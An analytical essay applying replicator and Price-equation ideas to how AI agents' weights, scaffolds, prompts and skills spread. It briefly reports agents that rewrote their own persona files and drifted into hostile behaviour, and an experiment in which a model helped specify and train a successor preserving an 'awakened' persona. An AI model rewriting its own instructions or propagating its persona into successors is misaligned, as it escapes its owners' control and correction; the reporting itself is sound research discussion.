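Outside OpenHands, the tuned models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The Nebius model gained about 25 points over its base in OpenHands, 19 in Claude Code, 8 in OpenCode and 6 in mini-swe-agent. So tuning to one scaffold usually led to a smaller gain in the others rather than a loss. The smaller gain is still a disadvantage if a rival model gains as much in every scaffold.

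The researchers then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 576 successful runs in Claude Code. Its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-swe-agent and from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode, though the last gain could be chance. The tuned model scored 54.6% in a later release of Claude Code, so the match between the model and Claude Code survived at least one round of updates.

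Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gaps between scaffolds largely to planning, including when an agent stops exploring and starts editing. All their training records included a planning stage. They had no comparison group trained on similar runs without one, so the improvement may have come from learning Claude Code's other habits.

A model trained in only one scaffold can still work in another. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares two ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model on machine-learning tasks, each using a single scaffold. In a scaffold new to both versions, the one fine-tuned on recorded runs produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time, while the one trained in the sandbox did so 83.9% of the time.

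Scaffold developers can also do what restorer genes do. OpenCode's developers, for example, could recover much of SWE-Lego's lost performance by adding code to read its tool calls. Two of the other models failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers worked around a conflict over context length. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a smaller mismatch, in which one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in two other scaffolds. The deficit was associated with responses that hit a length limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue.

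OpenCode's developers have good reason to fix such problems, because people use OpenCode with models from many companies. Anthropic has less reason to make Claude Code work well with a competitor's model. The shared-route rule predicts this difference, but nobody has compared how often the two kinds of developer write such fixes.

### Qwen Code and Gemini's scaffold

A scaffold can be copied without its original model. Alibaba made Qwen Code by forking Gemini CLI, but Gemini's weights stayed with Google. The scaffold code could then spread through Qwen Code as well as Gemini CLI, and any improvement Google had made to the forked code could help a rival model attract users.

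Whether the fork reduced linkage depends on which piece of code we follow. If people mostly use Gemini CLI with Gemini models and Qwen Code with Qwen models, D between scaffold and model is high. But a function that Alibaba copied and left unchanged is in both products. Among their users, it occurs with every model, so D between that function and the model is zero.

Plant breeders also create new pairings of genomes when they cross species, some of which work badly. *Causes and consequences of cytonuclear incompatibility in hybrids of flowering plants* describes hybrids with yellowed leaves or sterile seeds, caused by mismatches between the nuclear genes and those of the mitochondria or chloroplasts (which carry out photosynthesis). These mismatches often occur where proteins from two genomes have to fit together.

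Scaffolds have a similar weak point. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared 35 releases of Qwen Code, declines in quality most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. But they didn't run the same releases with a Gemini model, so they can't show whether the fork itself caused a mismatch.

### Which part would be the organelle?

A mitochondrion can be copied only inside a cell, so the part of an agent that most resembles one is whichever part can't be copied without its partner. The weights are like a mitochondrion in that a scaffold encloses them and the agent can do nothing without them, but people can run the same weights in many scaffolds and can copy open weights with no scaffold at all.

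Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did in Thangarajah and colleagues' experiment, even though it may look like such a part. The researchers also tried running other companies' models in OpenAI's Codex, but it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges. On that evidence, Codex was harder to separate from its usual models than Claude Code was, though a better translation program might have worked.

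A customer's fine-tuned version of a closed OpenAI model is a closer match to an organelle genome, because the customer can't move it and OpenAI retires it along with its parent model. It would no longer resemble one if OpenAI gave the customer the full set of fine-tuned weights, even though the weights themselves would be unchanged.

Mitochondria gradually became inseparable from cells. Camus and colleagues describe how microbes that can spread both by infection and by inheritance come to rely more on inheritance when their hosts keep multiplying. The microbes' success then depends on how well the host reproduces, which favours microbes that help the host. Later they lose the genes they would need to live alone. Many mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus, which now encodes about 99% of the proteins in mitochondria, according to *Eukaryotic Mitogenomes and Their Key Insights*. The mammalian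 mitochondrial genome encodes only 13 proteins.

Fine-tuning can similarly move content between an agent's parts. When Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder on runs in Claude Code, they put some of the scaffold's way of working into the weights. But Claude Code lost nothing, and the new weights still worked in other scaffolds. Mitochondria, by contrast, became dependent because they lost their own copies of the genes.

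The main difference between organelles and the parts of an agent is that most agent parts can be recombined at will. Mitochondria can no longer live outside cells, and a cell that loses them can't rebuild them from its nuclear genes. A hybrid plant has to keep the genomes it inherited, but an agent's owner can try a new model and switch back if it doesn't suit the scaffold. The owner also doesn't have to wait for someone to fix a mismatch, because replacing either part may solve it. Closed weights are a partial exception, since a vendor can retire a model and force owners to find a new one for a scaffold that worked well with the old one.

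## Replicator or extended phenotype: when one part is a product of another

Owners can combine an agent's parts almost freely, but one part may have produced another. If a model writes the SOUL.md it later runs with, that file might be a replicator or only an effect of the weights. Selection works differently in the two cases. If the file is only an effect, a good file helps the weights that produced it spread, and there is no separate line of files in which one version could replace another.

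### Why a beaver's dam is not a replicator

An organism's phenotype is everything about it that its genes affect, such as the colour of a moth's wings. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that biologists have no good reason to limit the phenotype to the organism's body. A beaver's genes influence how it builds its dam, which creates a pond where the beaver is safer from predators. If one gene variant leads to better dams, beavers with that variant leave more young and the variant spreads, just as it would if it had improved their teeth. Dawkins therefore counts the dam as part of the gene's extended phenotype.

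Beavers don't copy dams from dams. *The gene's-eye view of culture* (Baumard, André and colleagues, 2023) points out that beavers don't build on the dams of earlier generations to make better ones. If a flood leaves an odd bend in a dam, the next generation's dams won't have the bend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dawkins refused to call organisms replicators for a similar reason: they can't pass on changes in their structure.

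Dawkins also wrote in 2004 that a beaver dam counts as an extended phenotype only if differences between dams affect which genes survive. He didn't count an architect's buildings, because a building's design doesn't affect whether the architect's gene variants spread.

Being a replicator and being an extended phenotype are therefore separate matters, and a thing can be both.

### The alteration test

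The bend in the dam suggests a test for any part of an agent. Change the thing, let the usual process produce the next one, and see whether the change comes back. The test needs a control, because the next one might have had the new feature anyway. The strength of inheritance is then

r = P(feature in the next one, if we altered this one) − P(feature in the next one, if we didn't)

where P is the proportion of trials. Suppose we add the sentence "Give distances in kilometres" to 100 prompts and leave 100 others alone. If the sentence turns up in 96 of the prompts that follow the altered ones and in 2 of those that follow the others, r is 0.94. It would be 1 for perfect copying and 0 for dams.

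The control matters most when a model writes the prompts. A model may open every prompt with the same sentence, which can look like inheritance from one prompt to the next even though it comes from the weights. If the sentence were deleted and returned in the next prompt, the weights would be supplying it, much as beavers repair a hole in their dam.

### Copied prompts and fresh prompts

Prompts that people copy as text pass the test easily. When developers forked Cline to make RooCode, they took its system prompt too, so an odd sentence in Cline's prompt could have ended up in RooCode's. But a sentence Cline's developers added after the fork would reach RooCode only if someone copied it.

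When an agent hands part of its job to a helper agent, the model may write instructions for the helper that are used only once. Changing a word in them might change how that helper behaves, but the change wouldn't carry over to the next helper's instructions. So these instructions are not replicators, even if the model writes thousands of similar ones.

Prompts that a model writes for new tasks can still be an extended phenotype of its weights, even though no developer can have trained it to write the exact prompt for a task nobody had thought of. Training can produce a general ability to write useful instructions. Baumard and colleagues make a similar argument about animals. Bowerbirds use plastic chips, coins and rifle shells to decorate the structures in which they court females, and apes build nests with shredded newspaper. No gene evolved for using plastic chips, but the birds inherit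 the goal of attracting females and enough flexibility to pursue it with whatever they find.

Dawkins's condition also has to hold, so better prompts must lead to more copies of the weights. Suppose a company trains two versions of a model and releases the one whose helpers finish more jobs. Differences between prompts then affect which weights get copied, as differences between dams affect which beaver genes do. If neither the company nor its customers paid attention to the helpers' results, the prompts would be more like the architect's buildings.

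A freshly written prompt can also inherit from an earlier one that is in the model's context. If an agent looks up last week's instructions in its log and reuses half of them, r is between 0 and 1.

### Skills that a model drafts and people copy

Many skills begin as text from a model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 public skills and found explicit marks of AI generation in at least 14.4% of them. The true share is probably higher, because many generated files have no mark. But they kept only one copy of each exact duplicate, so the figure doesn't measure the share of skills in use that came from a model. One repository supplied 17,284 of the files, so one publisher's habits could shift the figure considerably.

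Once people start copying such a skill, it passes the alteration test regardless of who wrote it. Someone who installs a skill copies the folder and doesn't ask a model to write the text again. If the model put a wrong command in the file, every exact copy has it too, even if the vendor has since retired the model.

The skill may also stop being an extended phenotype of the weights that produced it. If Claude drafts a skill that people mostly run with other companies' models, the skill's success brings Claude no extra use.

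Some of the defects Zhang and colleagues counted could be traces of a skill's origin. Their program looked for details that tie a skill to one setting, such as the name of a particular model or a command that exists on only one operating system. It found them in 12.8% of the AI-marked skills and 4.6% of the others. A leftover model name may be useless to everyone who installs the skill, but it appears in each copy because it was in the original. The comparison doesn't show that models write worse skills than people do, because only some authors and tools mark their files, and careless authors may be more likely to leave the mark in.

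Zhang and colleagues suggest that many public skills are saved conversations. A developer solves a problem with an agent and then saves the exchange as a SKILL.md file. They didn't test this hypothesis, but it describes a way for the same text to change status:

| What happens to the text | Does a change to it come back? |
|---|---|
| During a conversation, a model writes out steps for cleaning up a spreadsheet | No, because the next conversation starts without them |
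| The user saves the steps as a skill | Yes, whenever this agent opens the skill |
| Other people install the skill | Yes, in their agents too |
| Someone deletes the skill and has a newer model write one from scratch | No, because the new text comes from the new weights |

The text can be identical, word for word, in the first three rows. What changes is how people use it.

People are more likely to write some skills from scratch than others. Zhang and colleagues examined 419 skills from very popular repositories that had no detected defects. These skills consistently contained procedures specific to one project or service, rather than tutorial material that a model could produce on demand. Copying a text is most useful when it contains something the weights don't, because any good model could rewrite a text without it. A text that does contain it is also the hardest to explain as an effect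 of the weights.

### Files that an agent edits itself

SOUL.md and MEMORY.md are harder to classify because an agent may both carry the file forward and rewrite it. If the owner allows it, an OpenClaw agent can edit its own SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues cite a few documented cases in which this led to personality drift and hostile behaviour, though these don't show how often it happens. Because of the risk, the researchers denied all thirteen of their own agents permission to change the file.

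That precaution also made it easier to separate the effect of SOUL.md from the effect of the weights. If the agents had rewritten their personas during the week, part of each file would have been the model's output.

A file that an agent edits passes the alteration test, at least for a while. A sentence that the owner adds on Monday is still there on Tuesday unless the agent removes it. But each rewrite may also bring the file closer to what the model would have written by itself. A simple formula for this is

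x(t + 1) = h · x(t) + (1 − h) · w

where x(t) is some trait of the file after t rewrites, such as how blunt its tone is, and w is the bluntness the model would choose if it wrote the file from scratch. The number h, between 0 and 1, is the share of any departure from w that survives a rewrite. After n rewrites, the share that remains is hⁿ. If h is 0.9, about 35% of an owner's change remains after 10 rewrites and 0.5% after 50. Such a file is a replicator over a few days, but over a year of frequent rewrites it becomes an effect of the weights. If h is 1, changes never fade, and accidental ones accumulate.

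An owner who watches one SOUL.md grow more hostile can't tell whether it is approaching what the model would write anyway or accumulating chance edits. To find out, researchers could give each of many agents running the same model one of two very different SOUL.md files, then let the agents edit their files for several months. If the two groups of files became alike, h would be below 1. If they stayed as different as at the start, the files would be passing on their own content.

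A conversation can carry changes forward even if no one saves a file. Wilson and colleagues' agents each kept one long session running. When the session filled up, OpenClaw replaced the older part with a summary, so a mistake in one summary could reappear in the next.

When an agent edits its own SOUL.md, the new version replaces the old one, so editing alone doesn't make versions compete. Selection between versions can begin when an owner clones the workspace, or keeps several versions and goes back to the one that worked best.

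### When text changes the weights

Text can also shape weights. A developer can run a model under a system prompt, save its answers and train a model on them without the prompt, which is a form of distillation. If the prompt asked for short answers, the new model will tend to give short answers even without the prompt. Biology restricts this kind of influence through what Francis Crick called the central dogma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sequence of a cell's DNA can determine the sequence of a protein, but a protein's sequence can't be turned back into DNA.

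A change to the prompt does reappear here, in a sense. If the developer asks for long answers instead, the new model's answers will be longer. But the change reappears in the model's behaviour, and the wording of the prompt may be lost.

The biologist John Maynard Smith described a similar kind of copying in his London Review of Books review of Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype*. Dawkins had coined "meme" for a replicator in culture, such as a limerick. Strictly, Maynard Smith wrote, the meme is the structure in the brain that represents the limerick, and the spoken limerick is its phenotype. The meme spreads when someone recites the limerick and a listener remembers it. Cells copy genes more directly, using the old DNA as a template.

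Copying a prompt file such as SOUL.md is like copying a gene, because software reproduces every character, including instructions that no agent has ever needed. Training new weights on a model's answers passes on only what shows up in those answers. If the prompt has a rule about refunds that affected none of the saved answers, the new weights won't contain that rule.

In April 2026, researchers tried to move a whole persona this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to favour the persona in a system prompt from Reddit for an "awakened" AI. With help from a Claude model, the fine-tuned model then specified what a successor should preserve and produced conversations in character. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those conversations. Without any prompt, this copy rated the persona above the other identities offered, whereas the original GPT-4o had rated it below them. The same conversations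 had a much weaker effect on a Llama model.

Training had moved a preference for the persona into the weights, but much of the persona's style still depended on the prompt. When both models had the prompt, the parent couldn't reliably tell the successor's answers from its own, but when the successor ran without it, the parent nearly always could. The parent even tended to mistake an ordinary GPT-4o's answers for its own when that model had the prompt. The researchers also didn't change a detail of the prompt to see whether that detail came back, so the experiment isn't a full alteration test.

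Hintze's self-copying programs went from text to weights and back to text, and errors in the text came back too. Here the weights were an extended phenotype of the text, as a dam is of a beaver's genes.

### Are prompts and scaffolds only effects of human choices?

People write, choose and install most of these parts, so prompts and scaffolds may be extended phenotypes of human genes, as dams are of beaver genes. Baumard and colleagues make this argument about culture in general, including cosmetics, rituals and constitutions, which they say are not replicators. In their view, people invent such things to reach evolved goals, such as status or a mate, then improve them and abandon them when something more effective comes along. On this view, we explain an instruction in a prompt by what its author wanted.

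That often works. Developers seem to add most instructions because a project needs them at the time. For example, if somebody forgot to run the tests one day, that explains a rule about running them added the next day.

But a thing can be both a product of people and a replicator, as crop genes are. Wild wheat drops its grains when they ripen. Farmers harvested and replanted more of the grain that stayed on the stalk, so the gene variants responsible became common. Much more recently, engineers put a bacterial gene for herbicide resistance into soybeans. The gene is there entirely because of human decisions, and the plants still pass it on to their seeds, along with any change that someone makes to it. (Whether human choice also makes AI systems domesticated, as wheat is, is a separate argument.)

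Baumard and colleagues accept that new products can depend on those of earlier generations, a dependence they call "ecological legacy", but they see no need to add cultural replicators to evolutionary theory to explain it. Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. If a change to one prompt reappears in the next because someone copied the file, the prompt has passed the alteration test, whether or not we call it a replicator.

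The two views differ more over text that nobody deliberately kept. Copying explains why an instruction stays in a file after everyone has forgotten its purpose, and why a stranger's skill includes the path to a folder on its first author's computer. An author's goals don't explain either very well. They also don't explain why one of two equally useful skills has a hundred times as many copies as the other, if both authors wanted the same thing. To explain that, we have to know who copied each skill, how often, and whether its effect on agents influenced the copying.

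## Calculating which part selection acts on

We can calculate whether selection acted on each part from the number of copies made of each agent's weights, prompt, scaffold and skills. The answer can differ between parts, even those that did the same work in the same agents, and it depends on how we define "acted on".

### Lloyd's four questions

Biologists kept arguing about which thing selection acts on after Hull distinguished replicators from interactors. In 1988 the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd pointed out that they were also asking two other questions as if they were the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists all four: which thing interacts as a whole with its environment, which thing leaves copies, which thing benefits in the long run, and which thing shows the adaptation that selection produced.

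These questions can have different answers for the same agent. Suppose an accounting firm's agent processes invoices. Its AGENTS.md has a rule about when to check a total, and a separate skill contains the program that checks it. Staff have revised both files for two years, keeping the changes that reduced errors. The firm's other offices sometimes copy both files and sometimes only one.

| Question | Answer for the invoice agent | Reason |
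|---|---|---|
| What interacts? | The whole agent | Staff see only whether it handled the invoice correctly |
| What leaves copies? | AGENTS.md and the skill, separately | An office can copy either file without the other |
| What benefits? | Perhaps the weights | Every new agent adds to demand for the model |
| What shows the adaptation? | The two files together | The rule and the program fit each other, and neither prevents errors alone |

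Whether the weights count as a beneficiary depends on the definition. Dawkins required a beneficiary to have started the chain of causes that led to the success. The files meet that standard, but weights that happened to be in a successful agent don't.

"Adaptation" has two meanings as well. Dark wings in peppered moths are an adaptation in the weak sense that selection made them common, though dark moths existed from the start. Some biologists reserve the word for cases like the beaks of Darwin's finches, which changed over many rounds of selection into shapes that their ancestors didn't have. An office that swaps one ready-made persona for another is like the moth case, and one that spends two years making revisions that build on each other is like the finch case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common mistake in this debate is to assume that whatever interacts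 must also show adaptations. For example, a firm could keep good agents and drop bad ones for years without producing any new design.

### The Price equation for one part

The question about copies has a mathematical answer. In 1970 George Price, who had once worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two terms. For part j of agent i, it is

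Δz̄ⱼ = Cov(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) / w̄ⱼ + E(wᵢⱼ · Δzᵢⱼ) / w̄ⱼ

Here z is any measurable trait of the part, such as the length of a prompt. The number of copies of the part that the agent leaves by the end of the period is w, counting the original as one if it is still in use. Δz is the average difference in z between the copies and the original. A bar or an E means an average over all the agents. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if parts with a higher z tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

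The equation follows from these definitions. In the new population, each original counts w times and its copies have the value z + Δz, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the two terms, because Cov(w, z) equals E(wz) − w̄ · z̄.

The covariance term measures selection, and the other term, transmission, measures changes during copying. Suppose one prompt has 20 lines and another has 40, for an average of 30. Owners make three copies of the short prompt and one of the long prompt, discard the originals, and add 15 lines to every copy. There are now three prompts of 35 lines and one of 55, for an average of 40. Selection changed the average by −5 lines and transmission by +15, so prompts got longer even though selection favoured short ones.

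Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, describes three similar simulations in which singers learn songs from one another. In the first, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but forgot some details. In the third, singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed that advantage. The average song became simpler in almost the same way each time. A trend in prompts or scaffolds is just as ambiguous unless somebody has counted how often each version was copied.

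The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything. Gardner (2020) argues in *Price's equation made clear* that it is valuable because it defines selection in general. Critics have likened it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. To apply the equation, we have to specify the units, the population they belong to, the trait, and the measure of success.

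For agents, the letter j is essential because an agent has no single fitness that covers both its SOUL.md and its weights. If an owner copies one agent's SOUL.md into ten new agents that run on a different model, w is 11 for SOUL.md and 1 for the weights. Nettle notes that anyone who treats culture as a second system of inheritance must also count two fitnesses. A singer with fifty pupils and no children would have a cultural fitness of 50 and a genetic fitness of 0.

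### Three conditions for selection on a part

Lewontin's conditions can be applied to one part at a time. Selection changes a part only if:

1. the part varies among the agents;
2. the variation affects how often that part leaves copies;
3. the copies keep the variation.

If every agent has the same weights, the covariance for weights is zero, however much they contribute to the agents' success. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which a few members already have the best behaviour for a new environment. The rarer they are initially, the longer selection takes, and if there are none it never succeeds. For example, if the ratio of a better prompt to its rival grows by 20% a month, starting with a tenth of the ratio adds about 13 months. In another version of the model, members learn by moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the best behaviour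 in each generation and pass on the improvement, which works even if nobody had that behaviour initially. In the Price equation, this improvement is part of the transmission term.

A part's variation can covary with copying without affecting it, because linked parts spread together. In the earlier linkage example, four-fifths of the agents with scaffold x had model A, and four-fifths of those with scaffold y had model B. If agents succeed 80% of the time with A and 60% with B, whichever scaffold they use, and owners copy agents in proportion to success, scaffold x rises from 50% to 54% of agents. Biologists call this hitchhiking. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* describes a similar case in which a gene with no effect spreads because its carriers also have a useful cultural trait.

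Biologists use regression to separate traits that contribute to success from traits that only accompany it. In this example, a regression on both parts would show no effect of the scaffold. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* quotes the developers of one such method, who warned that it can't demonstrate causes by itself.

An experiment is more convincing. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson trimmed the long tails of some male widowbirds and glued the feathers to the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer recount in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). This showed that tail length affected mating, but sons don't inherit glued-on feathers, so this variation couldn't spread. Similarly, an instruction that an owner types during a session but never saves to a file can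 affect an agent's success but can't spread.

### An experiment in which only prompts could evolve

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations in which prompts met all three conditions and weights didn't vary. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every round, each agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earned 100 units of currency for answering.

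In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free but each output token cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers chose a prompt at random from those of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite it for a replacement agent. The agents never learned the rules or their results.

The researchers also ran a neutral condition, in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random. Any consistent change there would have to come from the rewriting. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds:

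| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Rewriting alone appears to have made the agents in the neutral condition more accurate, but the change was not statistically significant. If the effect was real, rewriting might explain up to half of the 57-point gain in the market that punished mistakes. The share is probably smaller, because that market involved less rewriting, replacing only 0.74 agents per round on average. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition, which is good evidence of selection. In the market that charged for tokens, selection apparently outweighed any tendency of rewriting to raise accuracy.

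Mistakes carried no penalty in that market, yet accuracy collapsed. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents, since a model that writes out less of its working makes more errors. Selection for low token use therefore lowered accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the correlation to the model because the correlation appeared in all three conditions. So the weights influenced how the prompts evolved, even though the weights themselves couldn't evolve.

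### Two models and two prompts

The calculation is harder when more than one part varies. Suppose that agents use model A or B and prompt x or y. The four pairings are equally common, and these are their success rates:

| | Prompt x | Prompt y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Owners copy the model and the prompt in proportion to the success of the agents that contain them. After one round, the share of model A rises from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.75 / 0.70 = 0.536. The share of prompt x stays at 0.50 × 0.70 / 0.70 = 0.50.

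The Price equation gives the same result. If z is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, the covariance between z and success is 0.025. Dividing by the average success of 0.7 gives a rise of 0.036 in model A's share. For the prompts, the covariance is zero, so selection has acted on the model and not on the prompt.

Replacing prompt y with prompt x raises success by 0.3 in agents with model A and lowers it by 0.3 in agents with model B. These effects average to zero, and the difference between them, called the interaction effect, is 0.6. The prompt therefore matters a great deal to an owner who wants to improve one particular agent, even though selection has no effect on prompts across the population.

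Gardner explains that only the average counts because the covariance always equals the trait's variance times the slope of the best straight line relating success to the trait, even if that line fits badly. Here the slope for models is 0.10 and the variance is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.025. For prompts, the slope is zero, so the covariance is also zero.

### Copying pairs or re-pairing parts

Models and prompts have the same shares after one round whether owners clone whole agents or copy the parts separately. The pairings, however, turn out differently. If owners clone whole agents, the pairing Ax rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 0.321, and D, the measure of linkage, rises from 0 to about 0.054. If owners copy the parts separately and pair them at random, Ax rises only to 0.268 and D stays at 0. A second round gives different shares for the parts too:

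| | Start | Whole agents, round 1 | Whole agents, round 2 | Re-paired, round 1 | Re-paired, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.568 | 0.536 | 0.571 |
| Prompt x | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| Pairing Ax | 0.250 | 0.321 | 0.393 | 0.268 | 0.290 |
| D | 0 | 0.054 | 0.101 | 0 | 0 |
| Average success | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.704 | 0.707 |

Prompt x now spreads under both kinds of copying, although neither the prompt nor its success rates have changed. After one round of cloning, 64% of the agents with prompt x have model A, the model it works well with. After one round of re-pairing, the figure is 54%, only because A has become more common. Selection on one part can therefore begin because another part has changed.

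Cloning eventually produces a population of Ax agents, even if they are rare at first, unless chance eliminates them early. With re-pairing, the outcome depends on the starting shares. Prompt x does better than y only if more than half of the agents have model A, and A does better than B only if more than a third have x. If A starts at 40% and x at 30%, both decline. The population ends up all By, which succeeds 80% of the time, instead of Ax, which would succeed 90% of the time.

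*Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition* (Neher and Shraiman, 2009) studied the same contrast in simulated populations with 25 to 200 interacting genes. When reshuffling was rare, successful combinations multiplied as units. When it was frequent, each gene variant spread or declined according to its average effect. The boundary was sharp because a combination could multiply as a unit only if its growth advantage exceeded the rate at which reshuffling broke it up.

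The same rule gives a rough limit for the agents. Each Ax agent initially leaves 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 copies, so Ax can grow through cloning alone if owners re-pair fewer than 22% of agents per round. The limit falls to 11% once average success reaches 0.8. With only two models and two prompts, random re-pairing also creates many new Ax agents, so the boundary is less sharp than in Neher and Shraiman's simulations. Re-pairing would rarely recreate a good combination if agents had many interacting parts.

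*Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) explains that below the boundary, the winning variants are those in the best combination, which may not be the ones with the best average effects. Neher and Shraiman found that large populations ended up fittest when reshuffling was just below the boundary, because a little reshuffling produced new combinations to select from but too much broke up the good ones. For owners, this suggests trying some new pairings but cloning the agents that work well.

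A simulation's copying rule can determine in advance whether two parts are copied together. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users compare their results with those of a random peer and may copy the peer's model and attitude together. Either one also has a 0.25% chance of changing independently. Because the rule nearly always keeps the two together, the simulation can't show whether real users would copy them as a pair.

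### When copying the parts depends on different things

In the example with two models and two prompts, an agent's success determined the copying of both parts. In practice, different people copy different parts for different reasons. Suppose 100 agents run in scaffold P and 100 in scaffold Q. Both groups solve 70% of their tasks, but the agents in Q use twice as many tokens. Users copy scaffolds according to success, while model vendors run more copies of their weights when they sell more tokens.

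Suppose also that half of the agents use model A, mostly in scaffold Q, and half use model B, mostly in P. If an agent in P uses one unit of tokens, sales are:

| Model | Agents in P | Agents in Q | Units of tokens sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 20 + 160 = 180 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 80 + 40 = 120 |

The scaffolds have equal fitness, so each keeps half of the agents. But if each model started with half of the running copies, model A's share rises to 180 / 300, or 60%. Model A is no better than B at solving tasks. It has hitchhiked on scaffold Q, even though Q hasn't spread.

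Now suppose that users start copying scaffolds according to tasks solved per token. Q then leaves half as many copies as P, and its share falls from 50% to 33% in one round. During that round, higher token use still leads to more copies of the weights but fewer copies of the scaffold. The shared-route rule predicts this kind of conflict. The conflict weakens as users abandon Q, because model A then loses its extra sales.

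These numbers are invented, and a vendor's decisions depend on more than token sales. But agents can use very different numbers of tokens with similar success, as the 35 releases of Qwen Code did. As a parallel in human culture, *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness* cites several suggestions that selection for cultural success can spread biologically harmful traits.

### How the time scale changes the answer

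Suppose half of a company's agents use model A and half use model B, and the company neither switches models nor adds agents for a month. Both models' weights then have a w of 1, so the covariance is zero and selection can't act on the weights that month, even if one model is far better. In the same month, owners may replace prompts several times, and a scaffold such as Codex may go through about 50 releases. Over two years, vendors would probably retire most of the closed models in use, and the company would have to choose new ones.

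Parts that change quickly also adapt to parts that change slowly. A company might commit to model A for a year and copy prompts according to their success. With the success rates from the earlier example, the ratio of prompt x to prompt y would grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, and x would soon displace y. If the company then tried model B with prompt x, the success rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, so it would keep A.

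A company that starts with model B ends up with prompt y instead. When it tries model A with prompt y, success falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so it keeps B and never discovers that model A with prompt x would reach 0.9. Each company has tested the new model with a prompt selected for the old one. A fairer test would use the best prompt for each model.

Weights can sometimes change quickly. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates both the scaffold and the weights to improve an agent's performance on a task. Whether changes during training count as selection depends on which population we study. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism whose weights stay fixed once it is in use. On that view, training is part of an organism's development, and selection happens between lines of models.

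Soubki and colleagues instead treat a model's possible answers as the population. Training changes how probable each answer is, and the Price equation describes that change. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a random guess, so following suggestions tended to earn rewards. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

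Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change. All of the change was selection, because updating the weights doesn't alter whether a given answer follows the suggestion. If we counted models instead of answers, the same change would be transmission, because it is a difference between a parent model and its offspring. Selection between models would begin only if following suggestions affected how many copies people made of each model.

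## Experiments that change one part and hold the others fixed

The worked examples used invented success rates for models A and B. Researchers can measure real ones by replacing one part of an agent and rerunning the agent on the same tasks. A scaffold that helps one model may not help another, so researchers learn the most by running every model in every scaffold, which is called a factorial design.

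### Dividing the variance

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, break each score in a factorial experiment into five terms. For model m in scaffold h on run s,

y(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

where μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect, α, is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ, and β is the same for the scaffold. The interaction, γ, is the part of a pair's average that μ, α and β don't account for. The last term, ε, is how far one run lies from the average of all runs of the same pair.

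Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all the runs gives a sum of squares, SS, for each source of variation. If every pair has the same number of runs, these add up exactly to the total:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction) + SS(runs)

Dividing each one by the total gives its share of the variance.

The earlier example with two models and two prompts can be analyzed the same way. Model A succeeded 90% of the time with prompt x and 60% with prompt y, while model B succeeded 50% and 80% of the time. The average success rate is 0.70, the model effects are ±0.05, the prompt effects are zero, and the interaction is ±0.15 in every pairing. The squares of these effects are 0.0025, 0 and 0.0225, so the model accounts for 10% of the variance, the prompt for none and the interaction for 90%. But because all four pairings were equally common in the first round, only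 the model's 10% affected which parts spread in that round.

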